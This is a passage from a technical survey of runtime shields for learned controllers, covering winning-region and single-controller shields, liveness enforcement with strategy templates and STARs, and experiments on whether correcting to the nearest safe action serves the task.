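The two shields can behave differently on the same run. Rodríguez and colleagues use a version of the running example with 10 in place of 2, so that an input below 10 requires the next output to exceed 9, and an input of at least 10 is a ceiling for the current output. The inputs are 15, 15, 7, 5 and 10, and the learned component proposes 6, 5, 13, 16 and 11. They describe a shield that intervenes only at the last step, where it changes 11 to 10. A shield built on the winning region would do this, but one built on the counterpart of the controller that Strix returned would also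 change the 6 and the 5, because that controller's outputs are always at least 10.

They also prove that, in general, if a learned component already runs behind a shield built on one controller, placing a shield built on the winning region behind both changes nothing. This is because whatever the controller would output is also in the winning region.

### Why one controller is enough for numbers but not for propositions

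Earlier shields, which handled only propositions, could not sensibly use a single controller. When every output is a proposition, a choice fixes the whole output. For the road crossing, it would specify the colour of both lights. A shield that accepted only the controller's choice would have to replace every output of the learned component that differed from it, so the combined system would behave exactly like the controller and the learned component would serve no purpose.

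With numbers, a choice usually permits many outputs. When x is 100, the choice c₄ permits every integer from 2 to 100, and the learned component can determine which of these 99 values the system uses. When x is 2, c₄ permits only one value, so the proposal has no effect. The learned component's influence therefore depends on how finely the literals divide the outputs. If a specification contained the literal y = x + 1 and the controller always made it true, the learned component would be as redundant as it is with propositions.

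A practical advantage of using one controller is that the engineer can take it from any synthesis tool, including those that use bounded synthesis, a method that searches for controllers up to a given size. These tools are mature and never need to compute the whole region.

### The five steps again

The table repeats the five-step run with the same inputs and proposals. Both designs return the closest value they permit.

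| Step | x | State | Proposal | Choice it would make | Output with one controller | Output with the winning region |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | Free | 3 | c₄ | 3 | 3 |
| 2 | 4 | Free | 9 | c₅ | 4 | 4 |
| 3 | 1 | Free | −5 | c₂ | 2 | −5 |
| 4 | 0 | Floor | 7 | c₁ | 7 | 7 |
| 5 | 2 | Floor | 0 | c₆ | 2 | 2 |

Using the winning region leaves the proposal −5 unchanged, and only the two unsafe proposals, 9 and 0, still change. The total distance between proposals and outputs falls from 14 to 7.

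### The closest value across all permitted choices

At step 2, the region permits two choices, c₄ and c₆. The permitted output closest to 9 is 4 under c₄ and 1 under c₆. The basic construction doesn't specify which choice the shield should use, so the shield could return 1 and still be correct. To get the closest permitted output overall, the shield has to compare the two choices.

Rodríguez and colleagues prove that this is possible. Let F be the set of choices that the region permits at the current step, and for each c in F let y_c be the output closest to the proposal z among those that fit c. The shield returns the y_c for which

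|y_c − z| ≤ |y_d − z| for every d in F

Over the integers, each y_c exists by the argument for a single choice, and F is finite, so one of the distances is the smallest. According to the paper, the result also holds for other kinds of data. Over the real numbers, the result would again need a tolerance, because a single choice may have no closest value.

For the running example, the result comes down to four short formulas.

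| State | x < 2 | x ≥ 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Free | z | min(x, z) |
| Floor | max(2, z) | max(2, min(x, z)) |

The adaptive controller described earlier uses the bottom row in both states. Building in the top row would require a Boolean part that tracks the state and passes on every permitted choice. Rodríguez and colleagues list this use of winning regions as future work in their 2024 paper on adaptive controllers. The shields in their experiments find the closest value with a solver rather than with Skolem functions computed in advance.

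Returning the closest safe value at every step doesn't always minimise the total correction. Suppose the specification is □((y > 10) → ○(y < 0)), and the learned component proposes 11 and then 5. A shield built on the winning region accepts 11, because it is safe. The next output must then be negative, so the shield changes 5 to −1, a correction of 6. A controller that always stays between 0 and 10 would change 11 to 10 and accept 5, for a total correction of 1. The shield must choose each output before it receives the next proposal, so it can't compute which choice will lead to the smaller total.

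### How a faster abstraction adds corrections

A shield built on the winning region can still make unnecessary corrections if the abstraction has left out some reactions. In the running example, the redundant reaction is the one for x ≤ 0, which includes c₃ as well as the two choices available when x is 1.

Rodríguez and colleagues define which reactions an abstraction may omit. A valid reaction is minimal if no other valid reaction is a proper subset of it. A set of reactions is feasible if all its members are valid and it includes every minimal one. Any feasible set produces a Boolean specification that is realisable exactly when the original is. In the running example, the only minimal reactions are those for x = 1 and x ≥ 2, so the set containing just those two is feasible.

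A solver can check feasibility without first listing all the valid reactions. It confirms that each reaction in the set R is valid and then tests the formula

∀x ⋁ ( ⋀ ∃y f_c(x, y) for every c in r ) (for some r in R)

In words, every input allows all the choices of some reaction in R, and possibly others. The input 0 passes the test because the output 2 fits c₁ and the output 0 fits c₂, even though the input also allows c₃.

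To see why these conditions suffice, let m be a minimal reaction and take an input that leaves open exactly the choices in m. By the formula, R contains a reaction whose choices are all in m. This reaction is valid and m is minimal, so the two are the same. R therefore contains every minimal reaction.

Computing a feasible set is faster than computing all the valid reactions, and the resulting Boolean formula is smaller, but the shield no longer recognises the choices left out of the set. Suppose x is 0, there is no floor from the previous step, and the learned component proposes 1. The proposal is safe because the specification permits any integer here. But 1 is greater than x and at most 1, so it fits c₃, which the abstraction has dropped. The shield therefore treats the proposal as a violation and changes it to 0, which fits c₂, or to 2, which fits c₁.

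The gap grows as x falls, so the shield can shift a safe proposal by much more than 1. If x is −100, the missing choice covers every integer from −99 to 1. The shield would then move a proposal of −49 by 51, to either −100 or 2, even though −49 is safe. With all three reactions, it would accept −49.

In this example, an engineer can avoid the problem by abstracting the specification differently. Rodríguez and colleagues note that the translation can replace a larger part of a formula with one proposition, as long as that part contains no temporal operator. Let p stand for the whole condition (x ≥ 2) → (y ≤ x), with s₀ and s₁ standing for x < 2 and y > 1 as before. The specification becomes

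□[ (s₀ → ○s₁) ∧ p ]

For any x below 2, p is true whatever y is, so the only distinction left is whether y exceeds 1. All these inputs now allow the same two choices, one for outputs of at least 2 and one for outputs of at most 1. There is no redundant reaction to drop, and a shield built on the winning region accepts both 1 and −49. The translation had caused the problem by distinguishing outputs above x from outputs below it even when the specification didn't require it.

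### How fast the shields run

Wu, Wang and colleagues had already built shields for real-valued signals in *Shield Synthesis for Real* (2019). Their method works out which statements about the signals can be true together and uses this to restrict a two-player safety game. Rodríguez and colleagues compared their shields with this method on its 13 specifications. The table gives the average times per step.

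| Task | Wu and colleagues | Rodríguez and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Boolean step with the winning region | 0.47 µs | 0.21 µs |
| Boolean step with one controller | – | 0.17 µs |
| Any permitted output, real numbers | 557 µs | 157 µs |
| Any permitted output, integers | – | 157 µs |
| Smallest or greatest permitted output | – | 165 µs |
| Output closest to the proposal | – | 171 µs |

The newer shields produced an output about three and a half times as fast as the older method. Their Boolean step was more than twice as fast, even though its time includes correcting a bad proposal at the Boolean level and the older method's time covers only detecting one. The older method also works only for linear arithmetic over real numbers.

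Returning the closest output instead of an arbitrary one took about 9% longer. Using a single controller instead of the winning region saved only 0.04 µs per step, while finding a number took 157 µs. Speed is therefore little reason to prefer a single controller once the shield exists.

These times don't show how quickly a shield responds on a harder problem. The TurtleBot's rules involve multiplication, and the partitioner alone took 17 to 50 milliseconds per step. The comparison also covers only speed, so it doesn't show which method changes fewer safe proposals.

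### Permissive and intrusive shields

A shield is permissive if it leaves as many proposals unchanged as possible, and intrusive if it changes proposals that it could have accepted. The most permissive shield uses all the valid reactions and the whole winning region, so it rejects a proposal only if the environment could then force a violation. At the other extreme, Rodríguez and colleagues combine the minimal reactions with a single controller and call the result maximally intrusive. That name is slightly imprecise, because controllers built from the same reactions can accept different proposals. In the "free" state with x = 1, for example, a controller that picks c₂ accepts −5, while one that picks c₁ does not.

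They recommend a permissive shield if the learned component's behaviour should dominate, and an intrusive one if the specification should dominate, as in especially critical tasks. But both kinds satisfy the specification on every run as long as the assumptions of the proof hold, so an intrusive shield's additional corrections don't make a violation less likely and need some other justification.

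One argument for the maximally intrusive shield is that it is easier to build. An algorithm can always construct it for the specifications considered here, whereas computing a winning region may not finish, especially if the specification includes liveness. A single controller is also easier for a person to interpret. In the running example, an engineer can check two rules by hand, one for inputs below 2 and one for all others.

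A narrower range of outputs can also protect against faults that the proof doesn't cover. Suppose a power failure resets the shield just after an input of 0, and then the next input is 5 and the learned controller proposes 0. The shield built on the winning region restarts in the "free" state and accepts 0, which violates the floor of 2. The controller that Strix returned uses no memory, so the reset doesn't affect it and it outputs 2. A controller that used memory could fail in the same way as the shield.

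The argument for a permissive shield is that needless corrections discard what the component has learned. Suppose low outputs work best, and training has taught the component to output −5 whenever the specification permits it. With the Strix controller as the shield, the system would never output anything below 2, even when −5 was safe. The engineer might then blame the learned component for poor performance that the shield caused.

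A permissive shield also makes the record of corrections more informative. In the five TurtleBot runs that failed, adding the efficiency rule caused no further corrections, while adding the predictability rules caused 65. Rodríguez and colleagues take differences like this as evidence that the network had learned efficient behaviour better than predictable behaviour. That inference is sound only if the network broke a rule each time it was corrected. For a second set of TurtleBot runs, they list the shield's components as a partitioner, a Boolean controller and a provider, which is the design built on one controller. If the shield in the first set had the same design, some of the corrections may have been needless, and the counts don't show how many.

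An engineer can also choose an option between the two extremes by combining several controllers, without computing the whole winning region. This is possible because the construction that tracks a set of states works with any part of the region in which every state has a move for every input. In the running example, one could add a second controller that picks c₂ or c₆ when there is no floor and otherwise behaves like the first. At the first step, where x is 4, the combined shield would accept any output up to 4.

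However, accepting the proposal of 3 at that step would remove the second controller from the set, because that controller would have picked c₆. Only the first controller would remain at the third step, so the shield would still change −5 to 2. To avoid this, the engineer has to merge the states of the two controllers that impose the same requirements on the future. In this example, the merge would produce a single "free" state from which both controllers' choices are available at every visit, so the shield would accept −5.

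## Requirements that something eventually happens

A shield built on the winning region can enforce a safety property because every violation becomes unavoidable at some definite step, and the shield only has to act before then. A liveness property has no such step. Suppose that setting 5 on a machine runs a cleaning cycle, and the machine has to clean itself again and again:

□◇(y = 5)

The learned component tends to propose setting 8 and never proposes 5. A safeguard that intervenes only when it detects a violation will not detect one at any step, because the machine could still clean itself at the next step. The safeguard therefore accepts every 8, and the run as a whole violates the specification.

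The winning region doesn't help here, because the machine can still meet the requirement after any output. In *Adaptive GR(1)-Specification Repair for Liveness-Preserving Shielding in Reinforcement Learning*, Georgescu, Goodall and colleagues (2025) prove that their shield, which uses the winning region, keeps liveness achievable at every step but doesn't enforce it. Such a shield would stop a robot from leaving the charger's room through a door that locks behind it, but wouldn't make the robot go to the charger.

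### Why no rule permits every acceptable delay

A safety property has a most permissive rule, which allows every move that stays in the winning region, but a requirement such as "eventually reach the charger" does not. Suppose a robot next to its charger can either wait or go. It may wait any finite number of times before going, but not forever.

1. A rule that lists the permitted moves at each step has to forbid waiting at some point. Otherwise it permits waiting forever.
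2. Suppose it allows at most n waits. It then excludes the strategy of waiting n + 1 times and going, which is also acceptable.
3. A limit of n + 1 is therefore more permissive. The same holds for every n, so no limit is the most permissive.

An engineer can turn a requirement that something eventually happens into a safety property by setting a deadline. If the machine has to output 5 at least once in every ten steps, a shield built on the winning region accepts nine proposals of 8 and changes the tenth to 5. Maderbacher, Schupp and colleagues (2025), in *An adaptive, provable correct simplex architecture*, use deadlines with Simplex, in requirements such as "whenever ψ holds, φ holds within t seconds". They knew of no earlier Simplex design that enforced temporal requirements beyond conditions that must always hold.

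### How the adaptive controller keeps liveness

The adaptive controller doesn't need a deadline in its specification. The cleaning requirement has one literal, y = 5, so there are two choices, true or false, and both are possible for every input. A synthesis tool might return a Boolean controller that makes the literal true at every step. The output is then always 5, and the learned component's proposals have no effect. If the Boolean controller instead makes the literal true at every third step, and the learned component always proposes 8, the outputs are 8, 8, 5, 8, 8, 5 and so on.

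This works because the Boolean controller never receives the proposal. The correctness proof of Rodríguez and colleagues holds for every proposal for the same reason. The controller makes the literal true infinitely often whatever the learned component does, and each time the provider has to output 5. In a shield built on the winning region, by contrast, an accepted proposal helps determine the next state, so a learned component can keep the system in a loop that never includes the goal.

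Every correct Boolean controller for this requirement also has a deadline, because one with n states must make the literal true, and so output 5, at least once in every n steps. If it went n steps without doing so, it would pass through n + 1 states, counting the starting state, so at least one state would occur twice. The environment could then repeat the inputs between those two occurrences forever, and the machine would never clean itself again. The specification doesn't limit n, however, so a tool could return a controller that cleans the machine once in a thousand steps.

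### The learned component has no say in the timing

Suppose the learned component recognises quiet periods and proposes 5 at step 2 because cleaning would cause little disruption then. The Boolean controller has picked y ≠ 5 for that step, so the provider changes the proposal to 4 or 6. At step 3 the provider outputs 5, even if the machine is now busy. The component can choose freely among the other settings, but it can't bring the cleaning forward or delay it.

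An engineer could fix part of this by treating the proposal as an ordinary input and adding a second requirement:

□((z = 5) → (y = 5))

The controller must now accept every proposed 5. The Boolean controller also receives the information that z is 5, so that cleaning can count towards its obligation. The correctness proof still applies, because synthesis now covers every possible sequence of proposals as well as inputs. But the controller must be synthesized again, and the tool might still return one that also cleans on a fixed schedule.

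### Meeting a liveness requirement in name only

Many liveness requirements depend on the environment. A robot can't promise to deliver a parcel if its motion planner fails every time, so the specification has to assume that repeated attempts eventually succeed. A controller may be able to satisfy such a specification by making the assumption false. Take this example over the integers:

□◇(x ≥ y) → □◇(y = 5)

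A controller that always outputs x + 1 satisfies the requirement, because x is then never at least y and the controller has no obligation to meet. If x is never 4, the output is never 5. An adaptive controller built on this strategy would keep the formal guarantee but never run the cleaning cycle.

Conner, Luzier and colleagues (2026), in *Realizability Is Not Enough*, found a related problem in synthesised robot supervisors, which pick the robot's next action after each reported success or failure. When the assumption about retries was written in one way, the specification was realisable, but the supervisor could enter a cycle from which it could no longer reach the goal. They compared several formulations on six sets of tasks, including quadcopter flight. Only one formulation produced usable supervisors for all six sets with both encodings they tried. Their software now searches each finished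 strategy for such cycles and does not build the controller if it finds one. The same check would be sensible for a Boolean controller whose specification contains liveness assumptions.

### Strategy templates

Giving the learned component a say in the timing requires a description of many winning strategies at once. Anand, Nayak and Schmuck (2023), in *Synthesizing Permissive Winning Strategy Templates for Parity Games*, introduced one for games on finite graphs. A strategy template places three kinds of condition on the system's moves:

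- The system never makes an unsafe move.
- It makes a co-live move only finitely often.
- A live group is a set of moves that make progress towards a goal. If the system is infinitely often in a state where one of these moves starts, it makes a move from the group infinitely often.

In one example, the system has to visit state c or d again and again. From state a it can move to b, c or d, and from b the opponent can send it back to a. The live group consists of the moves from a to c and from a to d. The system may go to b a thousand times before it uses a move in the group, and it may use either one. If the move to d stops working, the system can use the move to c without solving the game again.

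A template avoids the problem of the waiting robot because its liveness conditions apply to the whole endless run, rather than listing the permitted moves at each step. Computing a template takes no longer in the worst case than computing an ordinary strategy. Templates for several requirements can be combined, but they sometimes conflict, and the method can then miss a solution that exists. In tests on 1,400 games, the method found the complete winning region every time.

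### STARs

A safeguard still has to act at individual steps, and a condition on an endless run doesn't determine when. Anand, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Follow the STARs*, solve this with counters. Their shields, called STARs (Strategy-Template-based Adaptive Runtime Shields), work with learned components that assign a probability to each action. If μ(a) is the component's probability for action a, the shield first computes

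- μ″(a) = 0 if a is unsafe
- μ″(a) = μ(a) − γn if a is co-live and the system has already taken it n times
- μ″(a) = μ(a) + γn if a belongs to a live group and the system has passed up n opportunities since it last used the group

Other actions keep their values. The shield replaces negative values with zero and rescales the values to add up to 1. It then removes every action whose probability is at most a threshold θ, rescales again and samples an action from the resulting probabilities. The enforcement parameter γ sets how quickly the pressure builds.

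Suppose the cleaning machine has only settings 5 and 8, and the learned component gives nearly all the probability to 8. With θ = 0.05, the probability of 5 rises as follows.

| Steps since the last 5 | γ = 0.1 | γ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% |
| 1 | 9% | 50% |
| 9 | 47% | 90% |
| 19 | 66% | 100% |
| 190 | 100% | 100% |

Without the threshold, the probability of 8 would shrink but never reach zero. With it, the counter of a live group can't exceed the larger of (1/θ − 1)/γ and 1. This limit is 190 for the smaller γ and 19 for the larger. The wait is usually much shorter. Even with γ = 0.1, the chance of a 5 within the first five steps is about 58%.

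The learned component can influence the timing, which it cannot do with the adaptive controller. If it assigns a higher probability to 5 during quiet periods, the machine is more likely to clean itself then, and each cleaning resets the counter. An operator can also change γ while the system is running, for example to send a robot to its charger urgently when the battery is low.

#### Correctness and reward

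The correctness theorem covers every specification in linear temporal logic, provided the run starts in the winning region. Its proof checks the three conditions. Unsafe actions have probability zero. A co-live action's probability drops by γ each time the system takes it, so it is zero after more than 1/γ uses. If the system kept avoiding a live group, the counter would grow until every action outside the group fell below the threshold. The specification holds on every run if the template treats the environment as an opponent, and with probability 1 if it treats the environment as random.

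Anand and colleagues also prove that if later rewards count for less and the specification is achievable from every state, γ and θ can be chosen to keep the reward lost to shielding below any given amount. This is because a small γ barely changes the early steps, which contribute most of the total reward.

For long-run average reward, the system must also be able to get from every state to every other. Otherwise, reaching the goal might permanently cut it off from its best rewards. The basic result covers goals that the system has to visit again and again, and it extends to other specifications under a stricter condition.

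These reward guarantees are weaker in practice than they sound. Keeping the loss small may require a small γ and a small θ, and both lengthen the longest possible wait. Under the conditions for average reward, any component that gives every action a positive probability visits the goal again and again with probability 1, even without a shield. According to the paper, these visits may be extremely rare, so the practical benefit of STARs in this case is to make them more frequent.

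#### The FactoryBot experiments

To measure that benefit, Anand and colleagues used FactoryBot, a simulated robot on a grid with walls. They trained the robot to maximise average reward without any information about the goal region, then added the shield. They ran it for 100,000 steps on each of 383 random grids, which ranged from 5 × 5 to 13 × 13 cells. The rewards were far from the goal region in 189 grids and close to it in 194.

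The baseline was a naive method that adds random exploration to the trained policy, so that the robot eventually wanders into the goal region. At a similar average reward, the robot with STARs visited the region much more often. With the naive method, visits were always very infrequent. Raising γ increased visits and reduced reward, and both effects were stronger when the rewards were far from the goal, because each trip took longer.

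The naive method is a weak competitor because it has no information about where the goal is. The researchers could not obtain the tools for the two closest existing methods, so the experiments don't show whether STARs outperform them. One of these, a 2019 method by Avni and colleagues, also blends a learned controller with an additional liveness objective. According to Anand and colleagues, it uses a fixed enforcement parameter, doesn't use the learned controller's probabilities and can't adapt to a new specification while running.

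### Finite graphs and simultaneous moves

STARs need a finite graph of the system's states and actions that shows which states can follow each action, but they don't need the transition probabilities or the rewards. For a simulated lunar lander with continuous positions, the researchers divided the state space into a grid and used a shield to steer the craft to its landing pad. *Universal Safety Controllers with Learned Prophecies* (Finkbeiner, Metzger and colleagues, 2025) presents a method for synthesising controllers for systems whose structure is not known in advance, but only for safety properties.

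The adaptive controller handles unbounded integers, but its Boolean specification is a finite game. A template could therefore, in principle, replace the single strategy and let proposals influence the timing, though the provider would still compute the numbers.

Researchers have since extended templates to other kinds of game. *Quantitative Strategy Templates* (2025) covers energy budgets and long-run averages. *Concurrent Permissive Strategy Templates* (Anand, Baier and colleagues, 2026) drops the assumption that the two players take turns, since the wind, for example, can change while a drone is flying. In its example, two robots move around a small grid at the same time, and one of them has to enter a green cell while the other is outside the green cells. The other robot can prevent this forever if the first robot's moves are predictable, but if the first robot picks its direction at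 random, it succeeds with probability 1, though with no fixed deadline. The 2026 method handles safety, goals that must be reached repeatedly, and conditions that must eventually hold for good. It too works only on finite graphs.

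## Whether the nearest safe value serves the task

Every permitted output satisfies the specification, so safety alone gives no reason to prefer the one nearest to the proposal. The reason is performance, because the nearest output is supposed to preserve most of what the component has learned. That argument has three premises:

- The proposal contains useful information about the task, even when it is unsafe.
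- Outputs that are close together have similar consequences.
- The distance that the controller minimises reflects what matters for the task.

Some robotics researchers prefer choosing a nearby action to switching to a backup. *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (2026) explains that a filter which always switches to the safest action ignores the task, and that the hard switching makes the robot jitter. Its own filter draws 100 or 200 candidate actions, discards those whose safety estimates are too low and executes the nearest of the rest. *From Words to Safety* (2025) also picks the nearest of several acceptable actions and reports smoother movement. These are good reasons to avoid abrupt switching, but they don't establish that the nearest safe action is the best one.

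### What an unsafe proposal is worth

When the vehicle is half a metre from a line it must not cross, a proposed command of −2 is corrected to −0.5. If the learned component proposed −2 because its target is near the line, the corrected command still brings the vehicle closer to the target. If it proposed −2 because a position sensor failed, the corrected command preserves part of the error. In the extreme case of the unconscious F-16 pilot, no part of the command was worth preserving.

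Even a good proposal shows only which output the component rates highest, not how it ranks the others. Suppose the permitted outputs are 2, 3 and 4, and the component predicts a reward of 10 for output 9, 7 for output 2 and 1 for output 4. It proposes 9, so the controller returns 4, the nearest permitted value, although 2 would have been much better.

For a single output, the nearest permitted value is the best one if the permitted values have no gap and the expected reward falls steadily as the output moves away from the proposal in either direction. All the permitted values then lie on one side of an unsafe proposal, so the nearest has the highest expected reward.

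### Safe values with a gap between them

Suppose a real number y steers a vehicle with an obstacle straight ahead. The vehicle passes safely on the left if y ≤ −1 and on the right if y ≥ 1. If the learned controller proposes −0.01, the nearest safe value is −1, and if it proposes 0.01, the nearest is 1. The correction therefore turns two proposals that differ by 0.02 into outputs that differ by 2 and send the vehicle to opposite sides of the obstacle.

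This can't happen if the safe values form a single interval, because moving two proposals to their nearest points in an interval never increases the distance between them. The same is true for several outputs if the distance is Euclidean and the safe set is convex, meaning it contains the line segment between any two of its points.

If the proposals alternate between −0.01 and 0.01, the vehicle swerves from side to side, even though each individual output is safe. An engineer can prevent this with an adaptive constraint that also uses the previous output. The controller would leave permitted proposals unchanged and replace any other proposal with the nearest permitted value on the same side as the previous output. After an output of −1, a proposal of 0.01 would give −1 again, while a proposal of 3 would still take the vehicle to the right.

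Without such a constraint, the adaptive controller's behavior depends on the abstraction. If y ≤ −1 and y ≥ 1 are separate literals, the Boolean controller chooses between them without receiving the proposal. If it chooses y ≥ 1, the proposals −5, −0.01 and 0.01 all become 1. If one proposition represents the whole condition, the provider can use values from either range. A proposal of −5 stays unchanged, but the output again jumps from −1 to 1 as the proposal crosses 0.

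Proposals in the middle of a gap can also come from averaging. Suppose the drivers in a component's training examples steered to −2 in 55% of cases and to 2 in the other 45%. If the component averages these, it proposes −0.2, which no driver chose. *Predictive Safety Filter for Multi-Modal Learned Policies* (2026) addresses this with a filter that receives the separate options and their probabilities, and favours a likely option that it can carry out safely. In 100 simulated scenarios, this method reached a goal 98 times when it planned 10 steps ahead and 99 times when it planned 20 steps ahead, without any collisions.

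### Choosing the distance

With several outputs, the nearest safe action can be a poor choice even if there are no gaps. Suppose the component proposes 0 for both a and b, safety requires a + b ≥ 2, and the expected reward falls by 9a² + b². The nearest safe action in Euclidean distance is (1, 1), which lowers the expected reward by 10. The action (0.2, 1.8) is further away but lowers it by only 3.6, because most of the change is in b, which affects the reward less.

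Lin and Xu (2026) choose the weights automatically in *Curvature-Guided Safety Filters*. Their filter uses the curvature of the action-value function, which estimates the long-term reward of each action, to find the directions in which changing the action loses the most value. They prove a limit on how much worse the filter's action can be than the best safe action, and give a condition under which it is better than the Euclidean choice. In simulations of a four-rotor drone, their filter kept the drone safe and lost less value than the Euclidean one.

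The adaptive controller could use a simpler version of this idea, in which an engineer assigns fixed weights to each combination of input class and choice. Weights that varied continuously with the input would require multiplying variables together, which linear arithmetic doesn't allow.

### Small corrections now and larger ones later

A distance measured at one step also does not account for later steps. *FAITH* (2026) lists as a limitation of minimal correction that the smallest change to the current action may not give the best result on the task. It may not even give the smallest total correction, as in the earlier example with the proposals 11 and 5. *Non-Myopic Safety Filtering with Learned Intervention Cost-to-Go* (2026) proposes learning an estimate of future corrections and using it to choose the current command. The safety condition remains a hard constraint, so an inaccurate estimate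 can make the robot less efficient but not unsafe.

A correction can also take a robot into situations that its training didn't cover. *From Demonstrations to Safe Deployment* (2025) tested filters on diffusion policies, which are learned controllers that imitate demonstrated movements. When a person was nearby, a control barrier function pushed the robot away, often into states from which the policy had trouble recovering. Another filter slowed the robot down but kept it on its planned path. In simulation, the task success rate was 51% higher with this filter than with the barrier function. Slowing down can change the command more than a push sideways does, but it keeps the robot in situations where its training is useful.

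### Kim and colleagues' navigation experiment

Kim and colleagues compared the nearest safe action with an arbitrary safe action for the same trained agents. Their simulated robot has to reach a target in an unfamiliar rectangular room, with its starting point, target and obstacles placed at random. A laser sensor (lidar) measures distances to obstacles along 23 rays, and the robot also receives its own position, its heading and the target's position. At each step, it turns by a chosen angle and then moves a chosen distance forwards or backwards.

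The agents trained with proximal policy optimisation for 500 episodes. The reward was 1 for reaching the target, −1 for a collision and −0.01 for every other step. The shield was added only after training.

The collision rules come from the robot's geometry. The robot may not turn right if any lidar reading is below a threshold calculated for that ray, and a similar rule applies to left turns. For forward movement a₀, each ray in front gives the rule

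l·|cos θ| ≤ W/2 → a₀ + H < l·|sin θ|

Here l is the measured distance, θ is the ray's angle from the robot's sideways axis after the turn, W is the robot's width and H is the sensor's forward offset. The left side tests whether the detected point is in the robot's path. If it is, the right side requires the robot to stop before reaching it.

A second set of rules prevents loops. The shield stores recent positions, headings and actions, divides their ranges into cells, and blocks the robot from repeating an action in the same situation while the earlier instance is still stored.

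Kim and colleagues tested two fully trained agents, two from an intermediate stage of training, and a copy of Expert A without lidar data. The table gives average success rates over 500 runs for each combination, with the collision rate without a shield in brackets.

| Agent | No shield | Collision rules | Collision and loop rules | Both sets of rules, nearest action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert A | 87% (3%) | 87% | 90% | 92% |
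| Expert B | 88% (3%) | 87% | 90% | 90% |
| Moderate A | 77% (1%) | 76% | 79% | 80% |
| Moderate B | 85% (4%) | 85% | 87% | 87% |
| Expert A without lidar | 22% (78%) | 40% | 47% | 69% |

With the collision rules alone, none of the agents collided, but the four agents with lidar succeeded no more often than before. Runs that would have ended in a collision ended in a time-out instead, with the robot moving back and forth. The loop rules got some of these robots unstuck and raised the success rates of those four agents by two or three percentage points.

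Choosing the nearest action then added at most two points for the four agents with lidar. That is no larger than the variation between random seeds, so these results provide little evidence for or against choosing the nearest action. For the agent without lidar, it added 22 points, far more than the variation. This agent still had the target's location, so its proposals probably pointed towards the target while the shield supplied the missing information about obstacles. An arbitrary safe action would have discarded that direction. This supports the premise that an unsafe proposal can contain useful information, at least when the shield has exactly the information the agent lacks.

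"Nearest" here means nearest in turning speed, because the optimiser minimised only the change in that value. Whenever the optimiser ran out of time, Kim and colleagues used an arbitrary safe action instead.

#### The remaining collisions

The agent without lidar still collided in about 1% of runs once the shield included the loop rules. Neighbouring rays are about 15 degrees apart, so at a distance of one metre there is a gap of roughly 26 centimetres between them. An obstacle's corner can fit into that gap, so the shield can allow a movement that satisfies every rule and still hits the corner. Kim and colleagues attribute the collisions to this incomplete view and say that more rays would prevent them. There were no collisions with the collision rules alone, perhaps because a robot moving back and forth in one place encounters fewer corners.

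For comparison, Kim and colleagues also trained agents with a constrained form of reinforcement learning designed to improve safety. The best five agents from 50 random seeds succeeded in 85% to 88% of runs and collided in 5% to 9%. They describe this as a marginal improvement over ordinary training, but the collision rates are higher than the two experts' 3%.

#### Testing and checking realisability

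A shield with too many rules may have no safe action left. To find out how often this happened, Kim and colleagues ran 500 episodes for each of nine versions of the loop rules. The table gives the number of episodes in which the shield found no permitted action.

| Steps remembered | 3 action cells | 5 action cells | 30 action cells |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 31 | 0 | 0 |
| 13 | 288 | 6 | 0 |
| 100 | 336 | 30 | 0 |

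A longer memory rules out more actions, and larger cells make each remembered action rule out more of its neighbours. The version with 100 steps and 30 cells had no failures in 500 episodes, but the realisability check showed that it can still run out of permitted actions. Testing is a weak substitute for this check because even if 0.6% of episodes ran out of permitted actions, a test of 500 episodes would still miss the problem about 5% of the time.

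The check can also be too strict, because it covers every state that the specification allows, including states that the robot can never reach. The unrealisable version might therefore never have failed in practice. For the navigation experiments, Kim and colleagues used a version that had passed, apparently the one with 13 steps and 30 cells. (Their text gives the two numbers in the opposite order.)

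#### Four agents crossing paths

The other experiment used Particle World, a simulation in which four agents must reach the opposite side of a map while keeping a minimum distance from one another. The agents had not learned to avoid collisions, and a single collision counted as failure. Across four trained models, the shield raised the success rate from 53–66% to 93–97%. The collision rate fell from 34–47% to zero because here the shield had complete information about all the agents.

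These results show that a shield can prevent collisions while still letting most agents reach their targets. They don't show whether the nearest safe action serves the task better than another safe action, because Kim and colleagues didn't compare the two in this setting.

### An earlier benchmark favoured random replacement

In a 2022 benchmark, revised in 2023, Krasowski and colleagues found that replacing unsafe actions with random safe ones worked better on average than projecting them onto the nearest safe one. The benchmark used two simulated balancing tasks, an upright pendulum and a quadrotor that moves in a vertical plane. All the safeguards used the same set of safe states.

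They trained agents with five configurations of standard learning algorithms, using ten random seeds for each. The configurations were proximal policy optimisation (PPO) with continuous actions, PPO with discrete actions, deep Q-learning (DQN), and two methods for continuous actions, TD3 and SAC. The table shows the average reward of the trained quadrotor agents, where values closer to zero are better. In the last two columns, the agents were also penalised during training whenever they triggered the safeguard.

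| Algorithm | Nearest safe action | Random safe action | Nearest, with penalty | Random, with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, continuous | −0.31 | −0.39 | −0.33 | −0.28 |
| PPO, discrete | −0.34 | −0.13 | −0.24 | −0.11 |
| TD3 | −0.25 | −0.19 | −0.22 | −0.21 |
| SAC | −0.20 | −0.15 | −0.19 | −0.15 |
| DQN | −0.09 | −0.05 | −0.05 | −0.06 |
| Average | −0.24 | −0.18 | −0.21 | −0.16 |

Every safeguard prevented all violations. Without a penalty, random replacement performed better than projection with four of the five algorithms, the exception being continuous PPO. Adding the penalty improved the average for both methods. On the pendulum, most combinations had almost the same reward.

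The advantage seems specific to random replacement. When Krasowski and colleagues replaced unsafe quadrotor actions with those of a failsafe controller, the average without a penalty was about −0.23, nearly the same as for projection. Their survey also mentions a 2023 study of energy systems by Ceusters and colleagues in which a failsafe controller instead did better than random replacement.

Krasowski and colleagues noticed that projection did badly partly because the nearest safe action is usually at the edge of the safe set, and taking it often leaves fewer safe actions at the next step. A few unsafe proposals in a row can leave almost none. The researchers suggest moving the action inside the edge by a margin that the system could learn.

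In the benchmark, unlike in the navigation experiment, Krasowski and colleagues ran the safeguards throughout training, so the rewards depend on what each agent learned with its safeguard as well as on the quality of the corrections. Without a penalty, the trained agents still needed projection at about 37% of steps on average, compared with about 8% for random replacement. The agents trained with projection had learned to propose unsafe actions and rely on the safeguard to correct them.

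### How correction weakens the learning signal

Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection*, explain how this can happen. For the vehicle half a metre from the line, the executed command is

y = max(−0.5, z)

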